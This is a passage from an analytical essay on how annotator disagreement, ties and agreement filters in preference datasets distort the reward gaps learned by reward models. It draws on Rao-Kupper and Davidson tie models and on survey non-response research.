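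This apparent support for the first premise has a different explanation. The researchers had new annotators relabel a sample with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". These annotators agreed with one another more on harmlessness pairs than on helpfulness pairs, often because they thought both responses were bad. In some pairs, both responses gave usable advice on killing birds or cheating in exams. The original annotators had to pick one anyway, so their choice could be close to random. Disagreement between models and labels is therefore a poor measure of disagreement about values.

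Yeh and colleagues also examined the pairs on which their own annotators disagreed. They traced 37% of the cases to different thresholds, as when two people see the same flaw but only one thinks it serious. Another 29% came from different criteria, 28% from subjective questions and 2% from mislabeling. These categories don't separate values from taste either, because different criteria include both the weight a person gives to helpfulness against harmlessness, which is a moral matter, and a preference for direct answers over follow-up questions.

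The cleaning rule for HH-Clean treats the two parts of the dataset differently. It deletes pairs with low agreement among the models from the harmlessness part, on the grounds that both responses are often bad, and keeps pairs whose disagreement seems to come from subjective preference. Deleting a pair of equally harmful answers may lose little useful information. But the rule relies on the models' votes, not on a reading of each pair, so it could also remove harmlessness pairs that people really disagree about.

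### How both readings can be true

These studies make it likely that most disagreement in general-purpose preference data comes from style, interpretation and errors. Filters may therefore remove mostly differences of taste, but still remove a large share of the moral pairs in the data.

Suppose a filter removes 1,000 pairs from a dataset of 10,000, and 100 of the removed pairs are moral ones. The share of moral pairs lost depends on how many the dataset had to begin with.

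| | Few moral pairs | Many moral pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs before filtering | 200 | 1,000 |
| Moral pairs removed | 100 | 100 |
| Other pairs removed | 900 of 9,800 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Moral share of the removed pairs | 10% | 10% |
| Removal rate for moral pairs | 50% | 10% |
| Removal rate for other pairs | 9% | 10% |

In both cases, someone who examined the removed pairs would find that nine in ten had nothing to do with morality. But in the first dataset, half of the moral pairs are gone, and their share of the data has fallen from 2% to 1.1%. In the second, the filter treats moral pairs like all the others. The general relation is:

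removal rate for moral pairs = overall removal rate × (moral share of removed pairs / moral share of all pairs)

Zhang and colleagues' results don't include the share of all pairs that raise a safety question, so they can't show whether such pairs are contested more often than average. Safety played a part in 16% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, and 39% of all pairs were diverging, so about 6% of all pairs divided annotators over safety. If 10% of all pairs raise a safety question, annotators were divided over safety in 62% of those, far above the 39% rate of divergence for the whole dataset. If 30% do, the figure is 21%, well below that rate.

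In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs were diverging, but the filter for the public release used a different measure of disagreement and removed only about 10% of samples. So even a perfect breakdown of the diverging pairs would not show what the filter removed.

Nobody appears to have published, for a preference dataset, what share of the moral pairs that annotators judged the filter removed, or how that share compares with other subjects. Wang and colleagues report agreement in HelpSteer3 separately for general, science, code and multilingual tasks, but they calculated it after removing the pairs with large disagreements, and none of these groups isolates moral questions.

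Research on other kinds of labels shows that disagreement can be concentrated in certain topics. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) compared the 20% of its items whose ratings varied most against the other 80%. Negative traits were almost three times as common among the disputed items, while sports and recreation leaned most strongly toward consensus. Discarding the disputed items would have removed a far larger share of the sensitive material than of the rest. However, these were ratings of national stereotypes, not comparisons of responses.

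*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to the kind of report needed. Two experts labeled questions about responsibility and blame, and the researchers removed the 1,161 of 8,800 questions (13%) on which the labels differed. They published the makeup of the data before and after the removal. The mix of question types hardly changed, but the frequencies of the different judgments shifted. Since all the questions were about responsibility or blame, the study cannot show whether moral questions are removed more often than others.

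The data for a direct measurement already exist. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries in which several annotators judged the same prompts and some explained their choices in writing. A researcher could mark which prompts raise a moral question, apply a common filtering rule such as requiring 70% agreement, and compare how often it removes moral prompts and other prompts. The written explanations would also help separate opposing moral views from differences of taste.

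## Comparison models that allow ties

The second premise of the argument is that dropping uncertain pairs distorts what a model learns. For ties, we can calculate the distortion exactly once we have an account of how ties arise. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967, and Davidson another in 1970. Each adds ties as a third outcome, and one parameter, to the Bradley-Terry model. The two often fit data about equally well, but deleting ties biases the result under only one of them.

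Below, A is the better response and d is the true reward gap, r_A − r_B. The calculations assume plenty of labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, so any error comes from the treatment of ties.

### Rao and Kupper's threshold

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from assuming that an annotator perceives the gap d with a random error that has a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve). The annotator picks A if the perceived gap is above zero, which happens with probability σ(d), and picks B otherwise.

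Rao and Kupper doubted that people can act on every difference, however small. Chen and colleagues quote their remark that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" because their perception isn't sharp enough. Their model therefore has a threshold, α. The annotator picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and declares a tie if it falls between the two. The probabilities are:

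P(A wins) = σ(d − α) = e^d / (e^d + v)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α) = 1 / (1 + v·e^d)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The tie parameter v equals e^α. At v = 1, the threshold is zero and the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. At higher values, two equally good responses tie with probability (v − 1)/(v + 1), which is one half at v = 3. Chen and colleagues used v = 3 in their experiments. They assumed that equally good responses tie half the time and did not estimate this rate from data.

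*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) extends the Rao-Kupper model from three answers to any ordered scale. A seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one option to a strong preference for the other, has six thresholds instead of two. In this model, a tie is the middle of the scale, and a slight preference is a perceived difference just large enough to cross the threshold between a tie and a preference.

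### Davidson and Luce's axiom

Davidson started from a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this rule, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. Suppose people prefer A to B by four to one when they have to choose. If they may also declare a tie, some will, but under Luce's rule the remaining votes still split four to one.

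The axiom leaves open how many people tie. Davidson added the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, meaning the square root of their product. Luce's axiom makes the ratio of wins e^d to 1, and the geometric mean of those two numbers is e^(d/2), so the three outcomes have these proportions:

P(A wins) : P(B wins) : P(tie) = e^d : 1 : δ·e^(d/2)

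Dividing each term by the sum of all three gives the probabilities. The tie parameter δ sets how common ties are. Two equally good options tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), which is one half at δ = 2 (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*).

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as a gated model, in which one step determines whether a comparison has a winner and a second determines which option wins. The second step is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't separate this way because its threshold affects both steps.

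The next table compares the two models when equal responses tie half the time. Each cell gives the chances of A winning, B winning and a tie.

| True gap | Rao-Kupper, v = 3 | Davidson, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 25%, 25%, 50% |
| 1 | 47.5%, 10.9%, 41.5% | 38.7%, 14.3%, 47.0% |
| 3 | 87.0%, 1.6%, 11.4% | 66.8%, 3.3%, 29.8% |

Ties become rare faster under Rao-Kupper, so data from many pairs could in principle show which model is right, but in practice they often don't. Bradley, one of the two statisticians behind the Bradley-Terry model, judged in the 1982 review *Paired Comparisons* that both models give very similar results in applications and that the choice seems to be a matter of intuitive appeal. Agresti's example supports this. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale. Agresti fitted the extended Rao-Kupper model and an alternative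 that is equivalent to Davidson's when there are only three possible answers. Their misfit scores were 49.8 and 48.2, and a correct model would be expected to score about 53.

Votes on a single pair can't distinguish the models. For the votes on the dying father (four for A, three for B and three ties), the Rao-Kupper model reproduces the shares exactly with a gap of 0.22, and the Davidson model does so with a gap of 0.29. The "true gap" therefore depends partly on which model of ties one accepts.

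### Deleting the ties

When a developer deletes the ties and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the rest, the learned gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins. Under the Davidson model, that ratio is e^d, where d is the true gap, so the learned gap is also d. In that case, deleting ties wastes labels and loses the information about how common ties were, but it doesn't bias the learned gap.

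Under the Rao-Kupper model, dividing P(A wins) by P(B wins) and taking the logarithm gives:

learned gap = d + log((1 + v·e^d) / (e^d + v))

The second term is positive whenever A is better, so the learned gap is too large. With d = 1 and v = 3, A wins 47.5% of comparisons, B wins 10.9%, and 41.5% are ties. Discarding the ties leaves A with 81% of the remaining comparisons, so the learned gap is about 1.47 instead of 1.

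Deleting ties widens the gap because it leaves only the decided annotators to represent everyone, and they are less evenly divided than those who tie. In this example, 81% of decided annotators choose A, while 62% of those who tie perceive a small advantage for A.

Deleting ties multiplies small score gaps by about 1 + t, where t is the chance that equally good responses tie. For larger gaps, it adds an amount that approaches log v, which is about 1.10 when v = 3. The better response still gets the higher score, so ordinary accuracy tests would miss the error. But in DPO with a β of 0.1, a gap of 1.47 instead of 1 makes the ideal model's odds of giving answer A rather than B about 110 times higher.

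Statisticians had a good reason to delete ties in other settings. The sign test is used only to determine whether people prefer one option more often than the other, and Bradley cites a 1952 proof by Hemelrijk that the test is most powerful when ties are omitted. But Bradley adds that the right treatment of ties depends on the purpose, and that estimating a product's potential market share surely requires a different one. A reward model has to learn the size of a preference as well as its direction, so its task is more like estimating market share.

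### Forcing undecided people to choose

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) examine forced choice. They assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and that anyone who would have declared a tie picks a response at random. Half of the would-be ties then go to each response, so A's share of the votes is P(A wins) + ½P(tie).

Liu and colleagues first prove that a fully trained Bradley-Terry model reproduces this share. Their main theorem then follows from setting σ(learned gap) equal to the share and solving for the gap. In an equivalent form, it reads:

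learned gap = d + log((1 + v² + 2v·e^d) / (2v + (1 + v²)·e^d))

This time the second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the gap shrinks. With d = 1 and v = 3, A gets 68% of the votes and the learned gap is about 0.77. The gap never shrinks by more than log((1 + v²)/2v), which is 0.51 at v = 3. The proportional loss is greatest for close pairs, where the gap shrinks by a fraction t², or a quarter at v = 3. Liu and colleagues argue that errors of this size matter because most learned gaps are small. For 83.6% of pairs in Anthropic's preference data, the average gap across ten reward models that other researchers had trained on that data was between −0.6 and 2.94.

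Counting a recorded tie as half a vote for each side gives the same result as picking a winner at random. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes earlier chatbot rankings that handled ties this way. Half votes are defensible if only the ranking matters. Firth and colleagues point out that when every option meets every other equally often, ranking by wins plus half the ties gives the same order as fitting the Davidson model. But half votes still make the gaps between options too small, and under the Davidson model with δ = 2, they exactly halve every gap.

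The theorem depends on undecided annotators choosing at random. But Rao and Kupper's model suggests that an annotator whose perceived difference falls below the threshold may still lean slightly to one side, and may follow that leaning when forced to choose. If everyone did so, A's share of the choices would be σ(d), and a Bradley-Terry model would recover the gap exactly.

| Treatment of ties when d = 1 | Rao-Kupper, v = 3 | Davidson, δ = 2 |
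|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Force a choice, undecided people pick at random | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Force a choice, undecided people follow a slight leaning | 1.00 | No prediction |

The direction of the error depends on why people report ties and on how the developer handles them. Deleting ties always gives a larger estimated gap than counting them as half votes, but we can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth without knowing how people reach a tie.

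The kidney experiment allows a rough check of the Rao-Kupper model. Fitted to the votes of the group with the coin option as a single comparison, the model gives a gap of 1.48 between the two patients. If undecided people follow their leanings, 81% of the forced-choice group should then pick the majority patient. This prediction is within about two points of the actual share, closer than the predictions from deleting the coin flips or counting them as half votes.

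The match may be partly luck, because pooling 15 questions mixes easy choices with hard ones. The same method predicts a share about 14 points too high on question 1 and about 19 points too low on question 10. Still, the undecided as a whole did not split evenly, which is a reason to check how undecided people behave before applying Liu and colleagues' theorem.

Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets without ties. Each learned gap corresponds to exactly one true gap, so inverting the formula recovers the true gap. If v is 3, for example, a learned gap of 0.77 implies a true gap of 1. They apply the correction during training by replacing the model's own gap in the loss with the corrected gap.

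As printed, this appears to work in the wrong direction. The loss is lowest when the number inside it matches the votes, so the corrected gap would settle at 0.77 and the model's own gap at about 0.58. To bring the model's own gap to 1, the loss would need to use the shrinking formula instead of its inverse. Applying the correction to the gaps of an ordinary, fully trained model would also work.

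The method improved results on Anthropic's data. With v set to 5, a very small language model's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. For a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a winner. But the correction never changes which of two responses scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures, so the gain in accuracy probably comes from a side effect on training and not from better estimates of the gaps between scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human-labeled ties to test on, and they chose v by trying several values.

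### What a recorded tie does in training

A developer who has recorded the ties can keep them and fit either model directly. If the model is right, the learned gap is correct. Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO. In both versions, a win for A pushes the two scores apart, as in Bradley-Terry, and a tie pulls them together. The pull is stronger in the Rao-Kupper version, about three times as strong as in Davidson's at a gap of 1 with the parameter values used above.

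A tie-aware loss puts no limit on the reward gap for pairs that annotators label as wins, so recording ties doesn't by itself stop a model from becoming overconfident about clear pairs. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reward Lightning* when they trained a reward model for videos with a loss of this kind. On easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one, the loss kept widening the gap, and the model learned to rely on superficial signs. They then capped the gap on easy pairs at a level set by the harder ones.

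Pulling the scores together makes sense only if a tie means that the responses are close in quality. Both models assume this, because they give each response one score, the outcome depends only on the difference between the scores, and a tie is more likely when that difference is smaller.

### Easy questions and equal chatbots

Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and can declare a draw. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

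If that were right, draws would be more common between chatbots with similar ratings. Tang and colleagues found almost no such pattern in 106,000 votes. Draws were rarer, by 4% to 11%, only among the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating differences. The type of question mattered more. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They reason that any chatbot can answer a very easy question, and that a very objective question has one right answer that both are likely to give.

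Chatbot rating systems predicted later votes, including draws, slightly better when they left ratings unchanged after a draw than when they treated the draw as a sign of equality. The improvement averaged 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Omitting the same number of votes at random made no difference.

The result is weaker evidence about preference pairs than it may seem, for two reasons. First, the ratings are for whole chatbots rather than individual responses. If two chatbots of very different ability both answer an easy question correctly, their responses are about equally good. A tie between those responses fits the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models well if each response has its own score, as in a reward model.

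Second, both models predict that the draw rate depends only weakly on the difference in ratings. A difference of 100 points on the usual Elo scale is a gap of 0.58. If equally rated chatbots draw 35% of the time, the Davidson model predicts 34% at that difference and the Rao-Kupper model predicts 33%. A draw rate that is nearly flat across most of the range is therefore weak evidence against either model.

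Users were less likely than average to declare a draw on the most subjective questions. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks may provoke stronger reactions. If moral questions do too, much of the uncertainty about them will appear as opposing votes, which a tie option alone will not capture. This remains a guess, because Tang and colleagues did not look at moral questions separately.

### When one scale is not enough

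Annotators can call a tie because two strong considerations conflict, even when the answers are not close in quality, as in the small-improvement argument. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a dying relative about a family secret. Answer A argues for honesty and answer B for kindness, and many annotators are torn because both arguments are strong. Someone then corrects a factual error in A, producing A+. Annotators prefer A+ to A 90% of the time, but 60% of them call it a tie whether they compare B with A or with A+.

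Neither model can produce this pattern with the parameter values used so far. If A+ beats A 90% of the time, the two must be far apart on the scale, so B can't be close to both. The best compromise is to place B halfway between them, where it ties with each about 31% of the time under either model. To reach 60%, the Rao-Kupper model would need a v of about 21, and it would then predict ties for 91% of equally good pairs. If the model uses one value of v throughout, fitting a few hard dilemmas would make it predict far too many ties on ordinary questions.

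How often judges declare a tie can depend on who is judging as well as on the gap between the responses. When Liu and colleagues asked two language models whether the responses in Anthropic's data were equally good, one labeled 847 pairs as ties and the other labeled 3,553. A single tie parameter averages over such differences between judges, just as it averages over easy and painful questions.

Adding ties doesn't fix inconsistent rankings either. Annotators might prefer an honest answer to a kind one, the kind one to a cautious one, and the cautious one to the honest one, because a different consideration stands out each time. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry and Davidson models both force such preferences into a single consistent order, which can distort the ranking.

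A divided population breaks the assumption in another way. Imagine that 100 annotators judge each of two pairs:

| Pair | Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar summaries of a news article | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Two opposing answers on assisted dying | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both models assign each pair a gap of zero. That is a fair description of the summaries, because nearly everyone finds them equally good. For the answers on assisted dying, the gap is zero only on average, because every person in the sample prefers one answer to the other. With one tie parameter for both pairs, either model would predict that 45% of annotators tie on each, which is too low for the summaries and too high for the answers.

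The raw counts do distinguish the two pairs. When votes split evenly, many ties suggest that individuals are undecided, and few ties suggest that they disagree. If a developer deletes the ties, the summaries are left with five votes against five and assisted dying with fifty against fifty, and a Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of zero from both.

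## Dropped pairs as survey non-response

Deleting a tie has much the same effect as losing an answer to a survey question. Survey researchers call a missing answer non-response, whether a person skips one question or refuses the whole interview. They worry about it because people who don't answer may think differently from those who do. Their methods help show when dropping a comparison is harmless and when it distorts what a reward model learns. In preference data, though, the developer usually removes the answer, often after an annotator has given it.

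### Three kinds of missing data

The statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into three kinds, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains in plain terms. Applied to preference data, they are:

- *Missing completely at random.* Every answer has the same chance of being lost, as when a server fault wipes a random tenth of the labels. The developer has less data, but what remains is still representative.
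- *Missing at random.* The chance of loss differs between groups that the developer can observe, but is the same within each group. If a project loses more labels in Malay than in English, for example, and the losses within each language are random, the developer can give the surviving Malay labels more weight.
- *Missing not at random.* The chance of loss depends on something the developer can't observe, such as the answer itself. In opinion research, this happens when people with weaker opinions respond less often.

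The simplest way to handle missing data is to delete every incomplete record and analyze the rest. If the data are missing completely at random, deletion only reduces precision, but otherwise it can bias the result. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the conditions under which an analyst can ignore why data are missing. For likelihood-based methods, the data must be missing at random, and the parameters that govern which data are missing must be distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. These conditions apply to reward models trained with log loss, because log loss is a negative log-likelihood.

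### What each practice removes

Under forced choice, an annotator who would have called a tie must record a win for A or B, and nothing distinguishes that label from a real preference. Missing-data methods can't be applied because the dataset has no visible gaps. The developer could ask the annotators again with a tie option to estimate how common ties are, but that would not show which of the old labels would have been ties.

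Deleting ties removes answers that the developer has already observed. Whether a label is kept depends on the answer, so the loss is not random, but anyone with the raw file can reverse it. The effect on the reward gap depends on how the undecided people lean. If they lean toward A in the same proportion as everyone else, as under the Davidson model, their leanings are missing at random and the gap is unbiased. If they are more evenly divided, as under the Rao-Kupper model and apparently in the kidney experiment, their leanings are missing not at random and deleting the ties makes the gap too large.

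An agreement threshold removes complete records. Every annotator has answered, but the developer deletes the pair because too few of them agree. An election office would do something similar if it published only landslide results. Each count could be accurate, but together they would make voters look far more united than they are.

### Keeping a pair if four of five agree

With few annotators, an agreement threshold also distorts the pairs it keeps. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the developer keeps the pair only if at least four of five randomly drawn annotators agree. The chance that at least four choose A is 33.7%, and the chance that at least four choose B is 8.7%. The developer therefore keeps the pair 42.4% of the time, and A is the majority choice in 79% of those cases (33.7 out of 42.4).

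The next table shows the same calculation for other pairs. The third column applies if the developer trains on all five labels of each surviving pair, and the last column applies if the developer replaces them with the majority label.

| People who prefer A | Chance that the pair survives | A's share of the surviving labels | Chance that the majority label is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
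| 60% | 42% | 71% | 79% |
| 70% | 56% | 83% | 94% |
| 80% | 74% | 88% | 99% |
| 95% | 98% | 96% | over 99.9% |

For the 60–40 pair, the true reward gap is 0.41. A Bradley-Terry model trained on many such pairs after filtering would learn a gap of 0.89 from the individual labels and 1.35 from the majority labels. Majority labels without the filter would give 0.77, so the filter and the majority vote each add to the exaggeration.

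When people are evenly divided, the pairs that survive filtering favor A and B equally often, so a model that learns from many similar pairs will still learn an even split. But each surviving pair shows at least 80% agreement, so a model flexible enough to fit pairs one at a time will learn strong preferences in random directions.

The filter also changes the mix of pairs. If half of a dataset consists of 60–40 pairs and half of 95–5 pairs, the 60–40 pairs make up only 30% of what remains.

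Adding annotators doesn't solve the problem. With ten annotators and the same 80% threshold, a 60–40 pair is kept 18% of the time, and in 93% of those cases the majority prefers A. With hundreds of annotators it would practically never be kept, because a larger panel separates clear pairs from divided ones more accurately, so the filter removes more of the divided ones.

### Selecting prompts and selecting labels

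A developer can drop many pairs without this distortion by choosing them based on the prompt. Suppose the developer leaves out all medical questions. The remaining pairs keep every label, so the labels for a pair that divides people 60–40 still split about 60–40. The model may do badly on medical questions, where it has to extrapolate, but if it is flexible enough, it will still learn the right probabilities for everything else.

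Selecting on labels is different because the same luck determines both which pairs survive and what their labels are. A regression escapes selection bias only if the unobserved factors that influence selection are uncorrelated with those that influence the outcome. The political scientist Adam Berinsky discusses this condition in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), citing earlier work by Achen. In the five-annotator example, the unobserved factor is who happened to be on the panel. A panel with unusually many A supporters makes the pair more likely to survive and also makes its labels favor A.

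A developer could therefore use one group of annotators to decide which pairs to keep and another to label them. The developer would still keep the 60–40 pair only 42% of the time, but the second group's labels would split 60–40 on average.

The filter on Reddit posts in the ETHICS dataset used votes, but it came close to selection by prompt. Every post had at least 100 votes, so a post that divides readers 60–40 had essentially no chance of reaching the required 95% agreement by luck. The vote shares on the remaining posts are therefore roughly right, but no divided posts are left to learn from.

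Statisticians often correct for uneven losses by reweighting. If a certain kind of record survives half the time, each survivor counts double. But reweighting cannot restore a kind of example that the filter always removes. In the five-annotator example, a weight of 2.4 would restore the number of 60–40 pairs but not their labels, because the filter removes every pair that splits three to two, and those make up 58% of the original 60–40 pairs. ETHICS is missing whole posts in the same way.

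The developer has an advantage over ordinary survey researchers because the rule that caused the losses is known. Among surviving 60–40 pairs, 18% should be unanimous for A, 61% four to one for A, 18% four to one for B, and 2% unanimous for B. A statistician who had the individual labels for many similar pairs could use those proportions to recover the original 60%. This requires annotators to judge independently, and someone has to decide which pairs count as similar. The correction can't be made for pairs that never survive, because there is no data to base it on.

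### Whether to offer "don't know"

Most survey organizations don't offer "don't know" as an answer to questions about policy. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) describes a 1979 finding by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser that many people were "floaters", who choose "don't know" if it is offered and otherwise give an opinion. In a later book, quoted in *The causes of no opinion responses to attitude measures in surveys* (2002), Schuman and Presser wrote that respondents generally "play by the rules of the game", choosing among the answers on offer. *No opinion filters* (Hippler, 1988) explains this by the norms of conversation. Asking people a question presupposes that they can answer it, so they rarely volunteer that they have no opinion unless the question makes this a legitimate reply. An annotator who can choose only "A is better" or "B is better" is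 in the same position.

Survey researchers also distinguish "don't know" from a middle answer such as "about the same". *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) treats the two as separate topics. Annotators usually have to use the same tie button for both, which is one reason recorded ties are hard to interpret.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues made the main case against such options, arguing that "don't know" invites people to satisfice, or do just enough to get past a question instead of working out what they think. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), they found across nine experiments in three household surveys that the option appealed most to the people with the least education. According to Elkjær and Wlezien, the experiments also showed that it reduced the number of usable answers without improving them. NVIDIA left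 out "equally good" for essentially the same reason, that it encourages fence-sitting.

Elkjær and Wlezien tested it again in 2022 with 4,810 Americans from an online panel. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and let a random half also answer "don't know". Both groups could skip any question. People without the "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while people with it answered "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times (15%). On the estate tax, 38.5% said they didn't know.

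The skip button, then, recorded almost none of the uncertainty that the explicit option did. This matters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators could skip a task but couldn't call the responses equally good. Paid annotators may behave differently from survey panelists, but few skips would be poor evidence that they were rarely undecided.

Elkjær and Wlezien's reply to Krosnick is that forced answers come partly from people who have no opinion and guess. (Whether such answers contain any real preference is a separate question, which needs repeated measurements.) Three of their results bear on this:

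- People who could say "don't know" but gave an opinion anyway were more confident in it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Satisficing alone gives no reason to expect that.
- Among the 18% who knew least about politics, removing the option moved opinion toward an even split by 5 to 10 percentage points on four of the eight policies. The best-informed people hardly moved on those policies.
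- Across everyone and all eight policies, removing the option moved opinion toward an even split by only 1 point, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The change was statistically significant on one policy, vaccine mandates.

Krosnick's objection is therefore only partly successful. It seems right for well-informed people and familiar issues, where offering the option reduces the number of answers but barely changes the balance of opinion. It is weaker when people know little. On the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade*, one of the four policies, opinion among the least informed moved by 7.2 points. Forcing a choice can make part of the public look more divided than it is, even on a famous moral controversy.

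The case for forced choice is also weaker in annotation than in surveys. An annotator who wants to save effort can pick a response at random as easily as they can mark a tie. Removing the tie option doesn't make them read more carefully, and it replaces their tie, which a developer could at least spot, with an apparent preference.

### When abstainers hold different views

Some people say "don't know" because they would rather not reveal what they think. Berinsky studied this with the 1992 National Election Study, a large American survey that asked whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children go to the same schools. The interviewer first asked whether people had an opinion, and 35.3% abstained. Support for government action was 49.4%.

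Berinsky suspected that some opponents were abstaining for fear of seeming racist, whatever their actual reasons for opposition. To test this, Berinsky fitted two equations together, one for whether a person answers and one for what the answer is. Both included age, education, income and other traits. A positive correlation between the parts that these traits leave unexplained would mean that people who answer are more supportive than otherwise similar people who don't. Berinsky estimated the correlation at 0.75, with a standard error of 0.22. Correcting for it reduced estimated support from 49.4% to 35.9%, which would mean that only about one abstainer in nine was in favor.

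A correction this large depends heavily on the model, since nobody observed the abstainers' opinions. Berinsky therefore applied the same method to a case with a known outcome, the 1989 New York mayoral election, in which David Dinkins, who was black, ran against Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. In a poll that ended the day before the vote, 14% were undecided and Dinkins had 56.4% of the support for the two main candidates. The model put Dinkins at 55.3% without the correction and 51.8% with it. He won 51.2%. The correction brought the estimate within 0.6 points of the result, though one election can't validate a method and some voters may have changed their minds at the last moment.

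Annotators may have similar reasons to be cautious. If their employer checks their work, those with an unpopular view on a sensitive prompt could find it safer to mark a tie or skip than to give their honest preference. If the developer then deletes ties, the remaining labels will overstate support for the respectable answer. This bias comes from discarding the ties after collecting them, whereas the bias in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment came from not offering such an option. A developer who offers ties and keeps them at least knows how many annotators didn't state a preference.

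### How far the missing answers could move the result

Someone who doesn't trust any model of the undecided can still calculate limits. The economist Charles Manski proposed worst-case bounds, which fill in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways. In the kidney experiment, McElfresh and colleagues recorded 581 votes for majority patients, 74 for minority patients and 275 for the coin. If everyone who chose the coin would have picked the minority patient when forced, the majority's share would be 581 out of 930, or 62.5%. If they would all have picked the majority patient, the share would be 856 out of 930, or 92.0%.

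The interval is 29.6 points wide, equal to the share of coin flips. In a Bradley-Terry model, its bounds correspond to reward gaps of 0.51 and 2.45. Deleting the coin flips gives a gap of 2.06, and counting them as half votes gives 1.22. Both values fall within the bounds, and the votes provide no reason to prefer either.

The group that had to choose provides a check:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share in the forced-choice group |
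|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 questions | 62.5% | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| Question 1 | 50% | 92% | 63% |
| Question 10 | 35% | 92% | 90% |

The bounds contain the forced-choice share in every row, including the two questions on which both simple rules failed. But they are wide, and on question 10 they are too wide to establish even which patient most people would choose.

Assumptions can narrow them. It seems reasonable to assume that the undecided lean toward the majority patient, but no more strongly than the decided do. The majority's share must then lie between 77.3% (the figure from half votes) and 88.7% (the figure from deletion). The overall forced-choice share falls within this range, but the shares on questions 1 and 10 fall outside the ranges calculated the same way for those questions. The groups are small enough that chance could explain these misses, but they show how an assumption that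 works on average can fail for a particular dilemma.

The same arithmetic applies to filtered datasets. The filters in HelpSteer2-Preference removed about three tasks in ten. If, for example, 60% of the surviving comparisons favored the longer response, the share across all comparisons could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. If a filter removed half of the moral pairs, the same 60% would give a range of 30% to 80% for those pairs. Outsiders can calculate these limits if a developer publishes just the number of removed pairs for each subject. They can't do so under forced choice, because no one knows how many answers are missing.

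Worst-case bounds also depend on the assumption that every undecided person has a hidden preference for one of the patients. If everyone who chose the coin wanted a fair lottery, no responses would be missing, and the right summary would be 62.5% for the majority patient, 8.0% for the minority patient and 29.6% for a lottery.

### Ties between closely matched chatbots

Ties are most informative if they are concentrated in close comparisons. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined this in Chatbot Arena, using pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes that had a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all the pairs and 21.1% among pairs in which the leading chatbot won no more than 60% of those votes. The tie rate fell as the margin, the leading chatbot's share of those votes minus one half, grew (correlation −0.575).

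Tang and colleagues found almost no such connection. The draw rate in their data was about three times Lee's median, so the two studies probably used different votes or counted ties differently. Lee also averages over hundreds of votes for each pair of chatbots, which removes much of the variation between prompts. But Lee's main analysis has only 34 well-sampled pairs, six of them closely matched, so the 21.1% may come from very few cases.

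Lee's figures are closer to the Rao-Kupper model of ties than to the Davidson model. The median margin in the main analysis was 0.32, or about 82% against 18%. If evenly matched chatbots tie 21.1% of the time, the Rao-Kupper model predicts ties in 15% of comparisons at that margin and the Davidson model predicts 17%. The observed rate was 11.4%, below both. Under the Rao-Kupper model, deleting ties exaggerates reward gaps. This is weak evidence for that model, since it compares medians from different groups of chatbots and neither model allows for differences between prompts.

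Lee deletes ties in the main analysis and describes the results as a best case. The purpose is to find out how many votes it takes to show that one chatbot is better than another. For a test at the usual 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of votes with a winner is approximately:

n = 2.63 / margin²

It takes about 730 such votes to show that a chatbot that wins 56% of the time is better. Counting ties as half votes reduces the margins. For one of the closer comparisons (the tenth percentile), the margin fell from 0.133 to 0.105, and Lee's estimate of the votes needed rose from 186 to 300. Counting every tie against the same chatbot raised the estimate to 385.

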